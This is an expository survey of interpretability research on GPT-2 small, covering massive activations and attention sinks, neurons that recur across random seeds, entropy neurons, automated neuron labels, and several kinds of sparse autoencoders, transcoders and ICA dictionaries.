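Sun and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with an extra slot in each head, to which any token could attend. When the slot's key and value were both learned, the massive activations disappeared and most attention went to the slot, with no change in the model's final performance. When both were fixed at zero, the massive activations remained, even though attending to the slot would have added nothing to the head's output. This may be because a zero key always scores zero, so a head can shift attention to the slot only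 by lowering the other tokens' scores. For the slot to get half the attention among 1,000 tokens with equal scores, each of those scores would have to be about −6.9.

Dial also removed the spike by training a GPT-2 model with separate parameters that overwrite the first position's stream after each layer. The stream's values there stayed between −3 and 3, the sink still formed, and the model reached a loss below 3. This model is hard to compare with an ordinary one because Dial's standard GPT-2 runs became unstable, possibly because of a bug. But both experiments show that a model can have a sink without massive activations. After LayerNorm, a few coordinates only need to be large relative to the others.

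### What deleting the coordinates costs

Wang deleted coordinates 447 and 138 from GPT-2 small at the input of every layer and again before the unembedding. The loss on ordinary text rose by 4.2 nats, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 67. Deleting two random directions raised the loss by 0.1 nats. Deleting the two coordinates also removed 57.5% of the model's improvement at predicting random tokens the second time they appear. The corresponding change was a 71.2% loss in GPT-2 medium and a 19% gain in GPT-2 large.

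This seems to contradict Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that GPT-2's predictions barely changed when they removed the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity. But they removed only one coordinate at a time, which left the other outliers in place, and they did so in one of the last four layers, after most heads had already run. Wang removed both coordinates throughout the model, including the layers where the sink has most of its effect.

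The 4.2 nats don't measure how much information the coordinates carry. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero, and perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity. When they set the same activations to their average values, it stayed at 5.47, so performance depended on the activations being present but not on their varying between inputs. Much of the damage in GPT-2 small may have the same explanation, since Wang's deletion also sets the coordinates to zero. But the deletion affects every position, and coordinate 138 does carry information about words, since its value in the embedding table tends to be higher for common tokens. Fixing both coordinates at their averages at the first position only would separate the effect of removing a constant the model relies on from the effect of removing information.

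### Effects on the other catalogues

SAEs are vulnerable because their training minimises squared error. A 1% error in a coordinate with a value of 3,000 adds 900 to the loss, while a 1% error in a value of 30 adds 0.09. An SAE trained on the raw stream at all positions will therefore learn to reproduce the first position before the others. This is easy because the vector there is almost constant, so one dictionary entry can capture most of it. The SAE could then explain most of the variance in the stream while describing ordinary tokens badly. Leaving the first position out of both training and scoring avoids the problem.

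Loss recovered can also be misleading, because its zero baseline removes the spikes along with everything else. If removing two coordinates adds 4.2 nats, much of an SAE's score may come from restoring them. SAEs on attention or MLP outputs don't reconstruct the accumulated stream, so they avoid most of this problem, except in the MLP layers that write the spikes.

Searches for important directions have the same weakness. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. In five of Wang's six models, its top two components align almost exactly with the two outlier coordinates (cosines of 0.93 to 0.998). It can therefore miss directions that matter for a particular ability, such as the two-dimensional subspace for induction that Wang found from the weights.

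## Neurons that recur across random seeds

Many of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons are polysemantic, so a researcher who picks one at random will often find no clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the neurons that do have one, and reasoned that a neuron is more likely to do one identifiable thing if it appears again when the model is trained from a different random seed.

### Matching neurons between models

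Gurnee and colleagues ran the five Stanford replications on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Neuron numbers don't correspond between models, so a neuron's counterpart could be any neuron in another model. They therefore computed the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one replication, Alias, and every neuron in the other four, about 5.4 billion pairs in total.

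The best of 36,864 candidates will match a neuron fairly well even if that neuron has not recurred. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues made a baseline by randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, which is roughly the same as rotating the layer. The mixtures contain the same information as the neurons, so they would match just as well if a neuron were no more meaningful than any other direction in the layer.

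Write $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ for the correlation of neuron $i$ in Alias with neuron $j$ in model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ for its correlation with mixture $j$. The excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\left(\max_j\rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

If a neuron's best matches in the four models have an average correlation of 0.80 and its best baseline matches average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if this excess is above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled.

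By this definition, about 1,530 of the neurons in Alias, or 4.16%, are universal, compared with only 1.23% in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. But size is probably not the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, and only 1.26% of its neurons are universal. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with similar weights, and a group of near-duplicates would raise the count without adding new functions.

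The models may also differ in what they compute. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differ only in seed. The larger models' predictions diverged, then grew more alike again late in training, while the smaller models' predictions never did. This makes the high share of recurring neurons in GPT-2 small more puzzling, since one would expect models with less similar outputs to have fewer neurons in common.

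### Families of universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test gives every token a yes or no, such as whether it contains a digit or whether spaCy labels it a plural noun. If $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is the answer and $\beta$ is the share of tokens with a yes, the score is

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

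The score is the share of the activation's variance that the test explains. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on 90% of tokens, and on the 10% that follow a comma it is 8 half the time and 12 the other half. The total variance is 9.4. Knowing whether a token follows a comma leaves only 0.4 of that unexplained, so the score is 96%.

| Family | What activates an example | Usual layers | Examples from |
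|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word | First two | Medium |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter, and more weakly tokens that start with it | First two | Medium |
| Previous-token | Any token that follows a comma | 4 to 6 | Medium |
| Position | A range of positions, whatever the text | 0 to 2 | Medium and small |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout | Medium |
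| Semantic | Places in Canada, medical abstracts, or text that isn't in English | Not given | Medium |

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, so layers 4 to 6 are about a quarter of the way through it.

Unigram neurons are the most common type. The embedding table already identifies each token, but some of these neurons make distinctions that the table doesn't. They can respond differently to "an" as a word, at the start of "anagram" and inside "Gigantism". Position neurons are odd because the model could store the same information in its position vectors. Alphabet neurons exist for 18 of the 26 letters.

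Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates within the same model. GPT-2 medium has 105 neurons that respond to the beginning of the sequence. Very few duplicates have almost identical weights, so Gurnee and colleagues favour two explanations. The duplicates may make independent errors that average out, or they may share one common function and differ in rarer ones.

The families don't cover all the universal neurons, and the paper doesn't report how many fit each one. Semantic neurons are the hardest to count, because an automated test for them needs a predefined list of topics.

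### Neurons that raise or lower sets of words

A full description of a neuron covers its effects as well as what activates it. For neurons in late layers, the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the direction the neuron writes, shows roughly how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit.

In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found three patterns:

- **Prediction neurons** raise a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.
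- **Suppression neurons** lower such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- **Partition neurons** split the vocabulary. One raises tokens that start with a space and lowers those that don't.

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. This pattern appears in all five replications of GPT-2 medium and in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia has separate input and output embeddings, so GPT-2's shared embedding table is not the cause. Gurnee and colleagues did not repeat the analysis on GPT-2 small.

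The suppression neurons for year tokens are most active when the next token is a year, which resembles the behaviour of head 10.7. Gurnee and colleagues think that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one could.

$W_U w_{\text{out}}$ leaves out the neuron's effect on the final LayerNorm, which can cause large errors. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the same shortcut on GPT-2 small's attention heads. They estimated each head's effect on the correct token's logit with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed, then compared this estimate with the effect of subtracting the head's output. The average error was 49% of the average effect.

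### Entropy neurons

Some neurons work almost entirely through that divisor. Gurnee and colleagues found the first such neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. It had unusually large weights but less direct effect on the logits than any other neuron in the model. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful.

The neuron makes the residual stream longer in a direction that the unembedding maps to almost zero. LayerNorm then divides the whole stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits. In a simplified case with two candidate tokens, logits of 4 and 2 give probabilities of 88% and 12%. Doubling the divisor makes the logits 2 and 1, and the probabilities 73% and 27%. The order stays the same, but the prediction is less certain, meaning its entropy is higher.

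When Gurnee and colleagues forced the neuron to large values, entropy rose. A neuron in the layer before it writes in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886) and lowers entropy. The result also holds in Alias, a replication of GPT-2 small, which has a similar pair with an even stronger effect. But in some cases a higher activation lowered entropy, and forced values don't show what the neurons do on ordinary text.

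*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) identified six entropy neurons in the last layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 small: 11.584, 11.1611, 11.2123, 11.2378, 11.2870 and 11.2910. About a dozen of the 768 singular values of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ are close to zero, so the matrix passes on very little from the corresponding directions. All six neurons write almost exclusively in those directions.

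To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues replaced its activation with its average and recorded the change in loss, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed:

$$\text{share through LayerNorm}=1-\frac{\text{effect with the divisor fixed}}{\text{total effect}}$$

For GPT-2 small's entropy neurons this share is as high as about 80%. For randomly chosen neurons, the two effects don't differ significantly.

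Baroni and colleagues' main experiment supports the mechanism. They replaced LayerNorm's divisor with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and continued training so that the model could adapt. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium then had no effect on the loss. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, though Baroni and colleagues acknowledge that losing the entropy neurons may account for only part of this. Further training weakened the neurons even when LayerNorm was left in place.

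### What entropy neurons do on repeated text

The strongest evidence for a practical role concerns neuron 11.2378. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly where the model was right but rose sharply where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, a word is misspelled as "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", the model gives a high probability to "otherapy" as the next token, and the neuron's activity reduces the loss when the text continues differently.

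The model often makes confident predictions on repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues showed it 100 tokens twice, limiting the activation of neuron 11.2378 during the second copy reduced entropy by up to 70%. On naturally occurring repeated phrases in web text, the reduction was at most 20%.

They then traced the neuron's activity to the induction heads. Forcing head 5.1 to attend only to the first token lowered the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4. But when they replaced the head's output with its average during repetition, the activation was still about 8. The neuron therefore seems to depend mostly on a general signal of repetition, and much less on which token the head is copying. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons regulate copying from the context more broadly.

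The signal reaches the neuron mainly through other components, including the MLPs of layers 8 to 10 and head 11.8. That head is one of the 93 with no established function, so its role in this path is a clue to what it does. Stolfo and colleagues did not work out the rest of the path.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. A model that cannot tell what comes next can limit its loss by predicting common words at their usual rates. The clearest examples are in Pythia-410M. One of them lowers the logits of common tokens, which brings the predictions closer to the usual rates because that model tends to overpredict common words. GPT-2 small also has token-frequency neurons, but its entropy neurons move its predictions towards or away from those rates much more. Without access to WebText,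 the researchers had to estimate the rates from OpenWebText.

### Neurons that switch heads off

A neuron could turn a head down by pushing its query towards the first token's key, since heads write little from that token. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head writes a vector 19.4 times shorter from the first token than it does on average from others. They searched for neurons with this effect using the score

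$$h=w_{\text{out}}^{\top}W_Q^{\top}k_1$$

where $k_1$ is the first token's key and $w_{\text{out}}$ is scaled to length one. A high score means that the neuron's activity should increase the head's attention to the first token.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the highest-scoring layer 4 neuron for head 5.0 by removing its contribution from that head's input alone. As the score predicted, the head then attended less to the first token and wrote a longer vector. The paper also gives examples in later layers, including neurons that switch heads on. All of these neurons are from GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 small's first token also has short value vectors in the middle layers, so the same mechanism is possible there, but this doesn't show that any particular neuron uses it.

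### When universal neurons appear in training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search on snapshots of the five replications of GPT-2 small, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the share of universal neurons at three thresholds.

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
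| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons are in place a quarter of the way through training. More than 80% of the neurons that are universal at one snapshot are still universal at a later one, and in layers 10 and 11 the figure is above 90%. Neurons in the middle layers change the most.

The number of recurring neurons depends more on the threshold than on the stage of training. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the count from about 890 to nearly 4,200. At a threshold of 0.5, the shares are higher than the original 4.16%, possibly because Nandan and colleagues compared Alias with one model at a time instead of averaging over four, or because they used far less text.

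Nandan and colleagues also ablated neurons by setting them to zero. They report that removing the universal neurons changes the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer, while removing all the others, 95% of the MLP neurons, changes little. The control set was probably much smaller than that, since ablating the first MLP alone reverses the model's answers on IOI. The paper doesn't give the control set's size, so the comparison can't show how much more a universal neuron matters than another. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, so removing them should do more damage.

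### Labels for every neuron in OpenAI's model

None of the searches for universal neurons included OpenAI's weights. Someone could add the original model as a sixth, since the replications use the same tokens, but for now nobody can look up which of its neurons recur. Its neurons do have machine-written labels.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual way to write and score neuron labels. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes the steps. One language model receives text with a neuron's activations and writes a short label. Another receives only the label and new text, and predicts the activations. The score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations.

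Here is an invented example for the words "The Kennedy family left Boston", with correlation as the score.

| | The | Kennedy | family | left | Boston | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "proper names" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.53 |
| Predicted from "surnames" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

The label "proper names" is too broad, and the score reflects this only because the text includes another kind of name.

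OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and described the vast majority as poor. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. According to SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability*, a summary of OpenAI's code repository, OpenAI also made labels for GPT-2 small, but by a different method, so the XL scores don't apply to them. The method used for XL does seem to work better on smaller models.

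A label with a high score can still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the GPT-2 XL neurons fire on all and only the text their labels describe, and whether changing a neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the labels that GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. OpenAI's own account gives a reason to expect this, since the labels describe only what activates a neuron. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops could be predicting a capital letter or counting sentences.

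Neuronpedia lists a release of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons from November 2026, although the site already had a section for them in 2025. Its labels come from OpenAI's method as modified by Johnny Lin. GPT-4 Turbo's label for neuron 6.2961 is about compound words and connected words or numbers. Four labels from Neuronpedia users all concern families or their names, though they differ in the details. GPT-4 Turbo found no pattern for neuron 0.2771 and called it "Neuron 4", a number that probably came from the prompt. Neuronpedia shows no scores for any of these labels.

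### The other 96%

About 35,300 of GPT-2 small's neurons are not universal. They have 54 million weights, or 64% of all the parameters in the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues found that, in general, the input to a universal neuron before GELU is usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one rare thing. The input to other neurons is roughly normally distributed. Adding up many small, unrelated influences would produce that distribution, so it is consistent with these neurons being polysemantic but doesn't prove it.

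A smaller group of neurons, mostly in the first quarter of the model, are active on nearly every token. They write in almost the opposite direction to the one they read, so each tends to remove part of what it reads from the residual stream. Few of them recur across seeds. Gurnee and colleagues list this pattern among the results they can't fully explain.

Failing to recur doesn't make a neuron uninterpretable, because the test requires one neuron to match one neuron. Suppose a neuron in Alias responds equally to $k$ rare, equally common and unrelated things, and a neuron in Battlestar responds to only one of them. Their correlation is roughly

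$$\rho\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

For three things this is 0.58. Subtracting a baseline of 0.20 leaves an excess of 0.38, so the neuron fails the test even if all three of its functions are easy to describe. The same formula applies if one model uses a single neuron for a concept and another divides the concept among $k$ neurons. Both models represent the concept, but the test does not detect this when $k$ is four or more.

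*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) finds meaningful neurons without looking for recurrence. It uses first-layer heads in GPT-2 small whose attention is stable enough for their combined output to work as a simple summary of the surrounding text. Once this approximation is calibrated on one sample text, the weights show which first-layer neurons respond to which properties of a passage. One neuron, for example, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method can find neurons that the sample text doesn't activate, including ones that a search through strong examples would miss. Nobody has compared these neurons with the list of universal ones, so some could turn out to be universal.

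Other neurons may make sense only in groups. In the greater-than circuit, no single neuron in MLP 10 can compute the answer, but the top ten together approximate it, so labelling each one separately would miss what they do jointly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the individual neuron is the wrong unit for explaining most of a model's behaviour, and they suggest repeating their search with the entries of a learned dictionary.

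## Feature dictionaries for every layer

Every layer of GPT-2 small already has a learned dictionary of the kind Gurnee and colleagues have in mind. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Joseph Bloom released twelve sparse autoencoders, one for the residual stream at the input of each layer. Each has 24,576 features, or 32 for every coordinate of the stream, and the twelve together have 294,912.

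These dictionaries describe everything in the residual stream at a given point, including what the MLPs have added, unlike the attention-output SAEs covered earlier. The layer 0 dictionary covers only the sum of the token and position embeddings. The layer 11 dictionary covers the stream as it enters the last layer, so none of the twelve covers the stream after that layer.

### How Bloom trained them

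Bloom trained each SAE on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, in passages of 128 tokens, with a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ of $8\times10^{-5}$ in every layer. Each SAE took about three hours to train, compared with 20 hours for an earlier run with twice as many features and a billion tokens. The weights are on Hugging Face as jbloom's *GPT2-Small-SAEs*.

Bloom at first credited much of the speed to ghost gradients, a method for reviving dead features. A dead feature never fires, so ordinary training never changes it. Ghost gradients add a loss term that trains dead features on whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. This term uses $e^z$ instead of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z$ is the feature's input, because $e^z$ is positive even when $z$ is negative.

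Within a day of the release, a reader noticed that Bloom's code computed $e^{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)}$ instead. For a dead feature, $z$ is negative, so this equals 1 whatever the text is, and the extra term can't help the feature learn when to fire. Bloom found that the dictionaries were still quite good. The later layers had few dead features because Bloom had made the dictionaries smaller, not because of ghost gradients.

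### Quality by layer

On this text, the unmodified model has a loss of 3.3.

| Layer | Active features per token | Features that ever fire | Variance explained | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 80.0% | 99.2% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 15 | 83.4% | 98.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 19 | 80.0% | 98.1% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 26 | 86.3% | 97.0% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33 | 97.7% | 95.8% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 44 | 99.7% | 94.9% | 3.45 |
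| 6 | 50 | 100% | 93.9% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57 | 100% | 93.1% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65 | 100% | 92.6% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71 | 100% | 92.1% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 54 | 100% | 91.1% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59 | 100% | 93.3% | 3.57 |

About 277,000 of the features fire at least occasionally, and nearly all the dead ones are in layers 0 to 3. The largest increase in loss, 0.27 at layer 11, lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 24%. A reader commented that an increase of 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, though on a different dataset. Bloom then agreed to describe the reconstruction as good only in comparison with earlier attempts.

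The table gives raw losses because the zero baseline makes SAEs on the residual stream look better than they are, as Bloom acknowledges in the training report *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*.

The reconstructions mostly get worse with depth, even though they use more features. One likely reason is that the residual stream contains more information in later layers. At layer 0 it contains only the token and its position, and each layer adds information computed from the context. The early dictionaries also have unused features, while the later ones use all of theirs, and the training report suggests making the later ones larger.

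The sparsity penalty could also act differently at different depths, because activations get larger as layers add to the stream. The comments contain conflicting accounts of this. Write $s$ for the size of the activations, and suppose that training minimises

$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{s^{\,p}}+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

If the activations double, the penalty doubles and the error term grows by a factor of $2^{2-p}$. In his post, Bloom, crediting Georg Lang, assumes a plain squared error ($p=0$), which quadruples, so the penalty matters less in later layers. One reader thought that the code divided the error by the variance ($p=2$), which would make the penalty matter more in later layers. Another quoted the line of code, which includes a square root, so $p=1$ and the balance between the two terms is the same at every depth. If Bloom trained with that line, the penalty doesn't explain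 the trend.

The added loss rises most between layers 2 and 3, from 0.07 to 0.18. Layer 3 is the first layer whose input contains the full spike that Dial found in coordinate 447. Errors in reconstructing the spike could explain this jump, but nobody seems to have tested this.

All these figures apply only to short passages. When another researcher evaluated the dictionaries on longer text, the loss was much higher. Logan Riggs found that the reconstructions get markedly worse after position 128, where the training passages ended. GPT-2 has a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions, and the SAEs' training data included only the first 128. Similar SAEs for a Pythia model, which encodes position differently, didn't have this problem.

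### One feature's public page

Neuronpedia has a page for every feature in Bloom's set. Feature 1681 in layer 5, for example, responds to text about Star Wars.

The main evidence on such a page is a list of passages where the feature is strongest, with the active tokens highlighted. Bloom originally looked for these examples in 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total. That is plenty for most features, but a feature that fires on one token in 100,000, at the rare end of what Bloom considers normal, would be active on only about 31 tokens.

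The page also lists the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most. This list comes from the same unembedding shortcut used for neurons, which ignores how later layers process a layer 5 feature. The list can still be informative. For example, one layer 2 feature responds to "President" and raises the logits of presidents' first names.

Finally, there is a label, which a person or a language model can write. The person who uploaded Bloom's dictionaries to Neuronpedia submitted a label for feature 1681, and GPT-4 scored it 96 out of 100 using the kind of test described earlier for neurons.

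A plausible label can still be too narrow. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) examined feature 29,658 from a larger layer 10 dictionary. Neuronpedia's label describes numerical values and symbols in mathematics or programming, but the feature also fires on repetitive, template-like text that isn't code.

The strongest examples also show little about what a feature does when it is weakly active. One commenter on Bloom's post reconstructed the stream from the few strongest features on each token and checked where a head attended. Three features per token were enough to make the head attend to "Mary" rather than "John", but it took more when "Martha" replaced "John". Weak activations may therefore carry the details that distinguish similar things.

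### A fixed number of active features

OpenAI released dictionaries for GPT-2 small in December 2023 and again in June 2024. The 2024 set uses TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest entries on each token and set the others to zero:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e x+b_e)$$

TopK makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. The penalty causes an SAE to underestimate how strongly features are active. If a single feature is active with true strength $a$ and the SAE reports $f$, training minimises $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$. The minimum is at $f=a-\lambda/2$, which is below the true strength. The drawback of TopK is that it gives simple and complicated tokens the same number of features.

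Neuronpedia offers OpenAI's attention-output dictionaries with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of TopK with other SAE types in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained several types of SAE, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2, presumably the small version. A TopK SAE with 64 active features explained 89.2% of the variance, compared with 83.3% for an ordinary ReLU SAE with 62.

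### Training on the model's output

The variance a dictionary explains can be a poor guide to how well the model will predict. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary for all the layers of GPT-2 small in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. It leaves 9.3% of the variance unexplained, about as much as Bloom's layer 10 dictionary, but it raises the loss by 0.76, compared with 0.22 for Bloom's. The two dictionaries were tested on different texts, but the texts probably don't differ enough to explain the gap.

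At Apollo Research, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore trained SAEs on the model's predictions. They put the reconstruction into the stream, run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged, and compare the new predictions $\hat y$ with the original $y$. The fullest version of their loss is

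$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\varphi\sum_i f_i+\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert\hat a_k-a_k\rVert^2$$

where $l$ is the layer with the SAE and $a_k$ is the stream at a later layer $k$. The last term is there because an SAE could otherwise get the right predictions by sending the model through a different computation.

Each SAE started with 46,080 features. The table compares the number of active features per token in SAEs that raise the loss by similar amounts.

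| Layer | Added loss | Ordinary SAE | Trained on output | Trained on output and later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015–0.020 | 73.5 | 33.4 | 36.2 |
| 6 | 0.12–0.15 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 0.12–0.14 | 162.7 | 62.3 | 70.2 |

So about half of what an ordinary SAE describes on a given token seems to matter little for the prediction. At layer 6, the version with the later-layer term also has fewer features that ever fire, 15,000 instead of 26,000.

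Training on the output alone also makes the stream in later layers differ much more from the original, and it produces quite different features when the random seed changes. Adding the later-layer term largely fixes both problems. The main remaining drawback is that end-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes activations at one point in the model but not how an MLP turns one set of features into another. To trace that through the MLP itself, one has to follow each feature through 3,072 neurons, each with its own GELU. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda instead train a wider, sparser substitute for the MLP. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and has to reproduce its output:

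$$\mathcal L=\Big\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

Suppose that feature $j$ of one transcoder writes direction $d_j$, and feature $i$ of a transcoder in a later layer reads direction $e_i$. Leaving out LayerNorm, the direct effect of $j$ on $i$ is

$$f_j(x)\,(e_i\cdot d_j)$$

The first factor depends on the text, but the second depends only on the weights, so a researcher can look up which connections are possible without running the model.

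The team trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. They also used transcoders to re-examine the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia lists no transcoders among its releases for GPT-2 small. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". If this is true of GPT-2 small, part of a transcoder dictionary would repeat the list of neurons.

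### Independent components

In the newest release, from November 2026, Liu and Han used independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method, instead of SAEs. Activations along a random direction are roughly normally distributed, but along a direction that responds to one rare thing, they are usually near zero and occasionally very large. ICA searches for the directions whose distributions are least like a normal one.

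One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which for activations $z$ with mean $\bar z$ is

$$\kappa=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,(z-\bar z)^4}{\big(\operatorname{mean}\,(z-\bar z)^2\big)^2}-3$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution. For a direction that equals 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, it is about 95. Component 192 of layer 0, which responds to the word "after", scores 298.

ICA can find at most 768 directions per layer, one for each dimension of the residual stream. The limit for the embeddings and twelve layers together is 9,984, but some layers converged only with fewer than 768. A full set of 768 is just a new set of axes, with nearly every component non-zero on every token. It can reconstruct the stream exactly, so loss recovered is no use as a test, and the case for ICA depends on how interpretable the components are.

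Liu and Han had expert annotators label 50 randomly chosen components of GPT-2 small. The annotators had high confidence in 44 labels, moderate confidence in four and low confidence in one. The remaining component was unclear. Liu and Han also tested labels on matched pairs of sentences. Component 368 of layer 10, labelled as gaming language, scored 21.5 on a sentence advising players to "save your ult" but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about waiting for guests before dinner.

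This test is more demanding than reading top examples, though the annotators worked only with components that had converged. Nearly half of the labels (23) describe single words. ICA components overlap only partly with SAE features. For the GPT-2 components in this sample, cosine similarity with the nearest SAE feature ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44.

### Why size changes the features

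If SAEs found the features that a model really uses, a larger dictionary should contain the same features as a smaller one, plus others. Bloom's feature-splitting set of July 2024, which consists of eight SAEs for layer 8, makes it possible to check this in GPT-2 small. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) almost certainly used this set, since Bloom is a co-author.

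| Features | Active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered, against zero | Loss recovered, against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
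| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Making the dictionary 128 times as large reduces the squared error by 58%, and each doubling helps less than the one before. The error shows no sign of leveling off at a point that would suggest a natural dictionary size.

Larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues compared the 1,536-feature dictionary with the 768-feature one and counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the larger dictionary's features (43%) were new. One responds to "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error is 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger one's is 0.29 higher. Adding all the new features to the smaller dictionary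 reduced its error by almost 10%.

The other features in the larger dictionary mostly rearrange what the smaller one already had. Sometimes one feature splits into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues saw this in their small model, where a feature for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Leask and colleagues also found features that each resemble several features of the smaller dictionary, as if the larger SAE had combined them.

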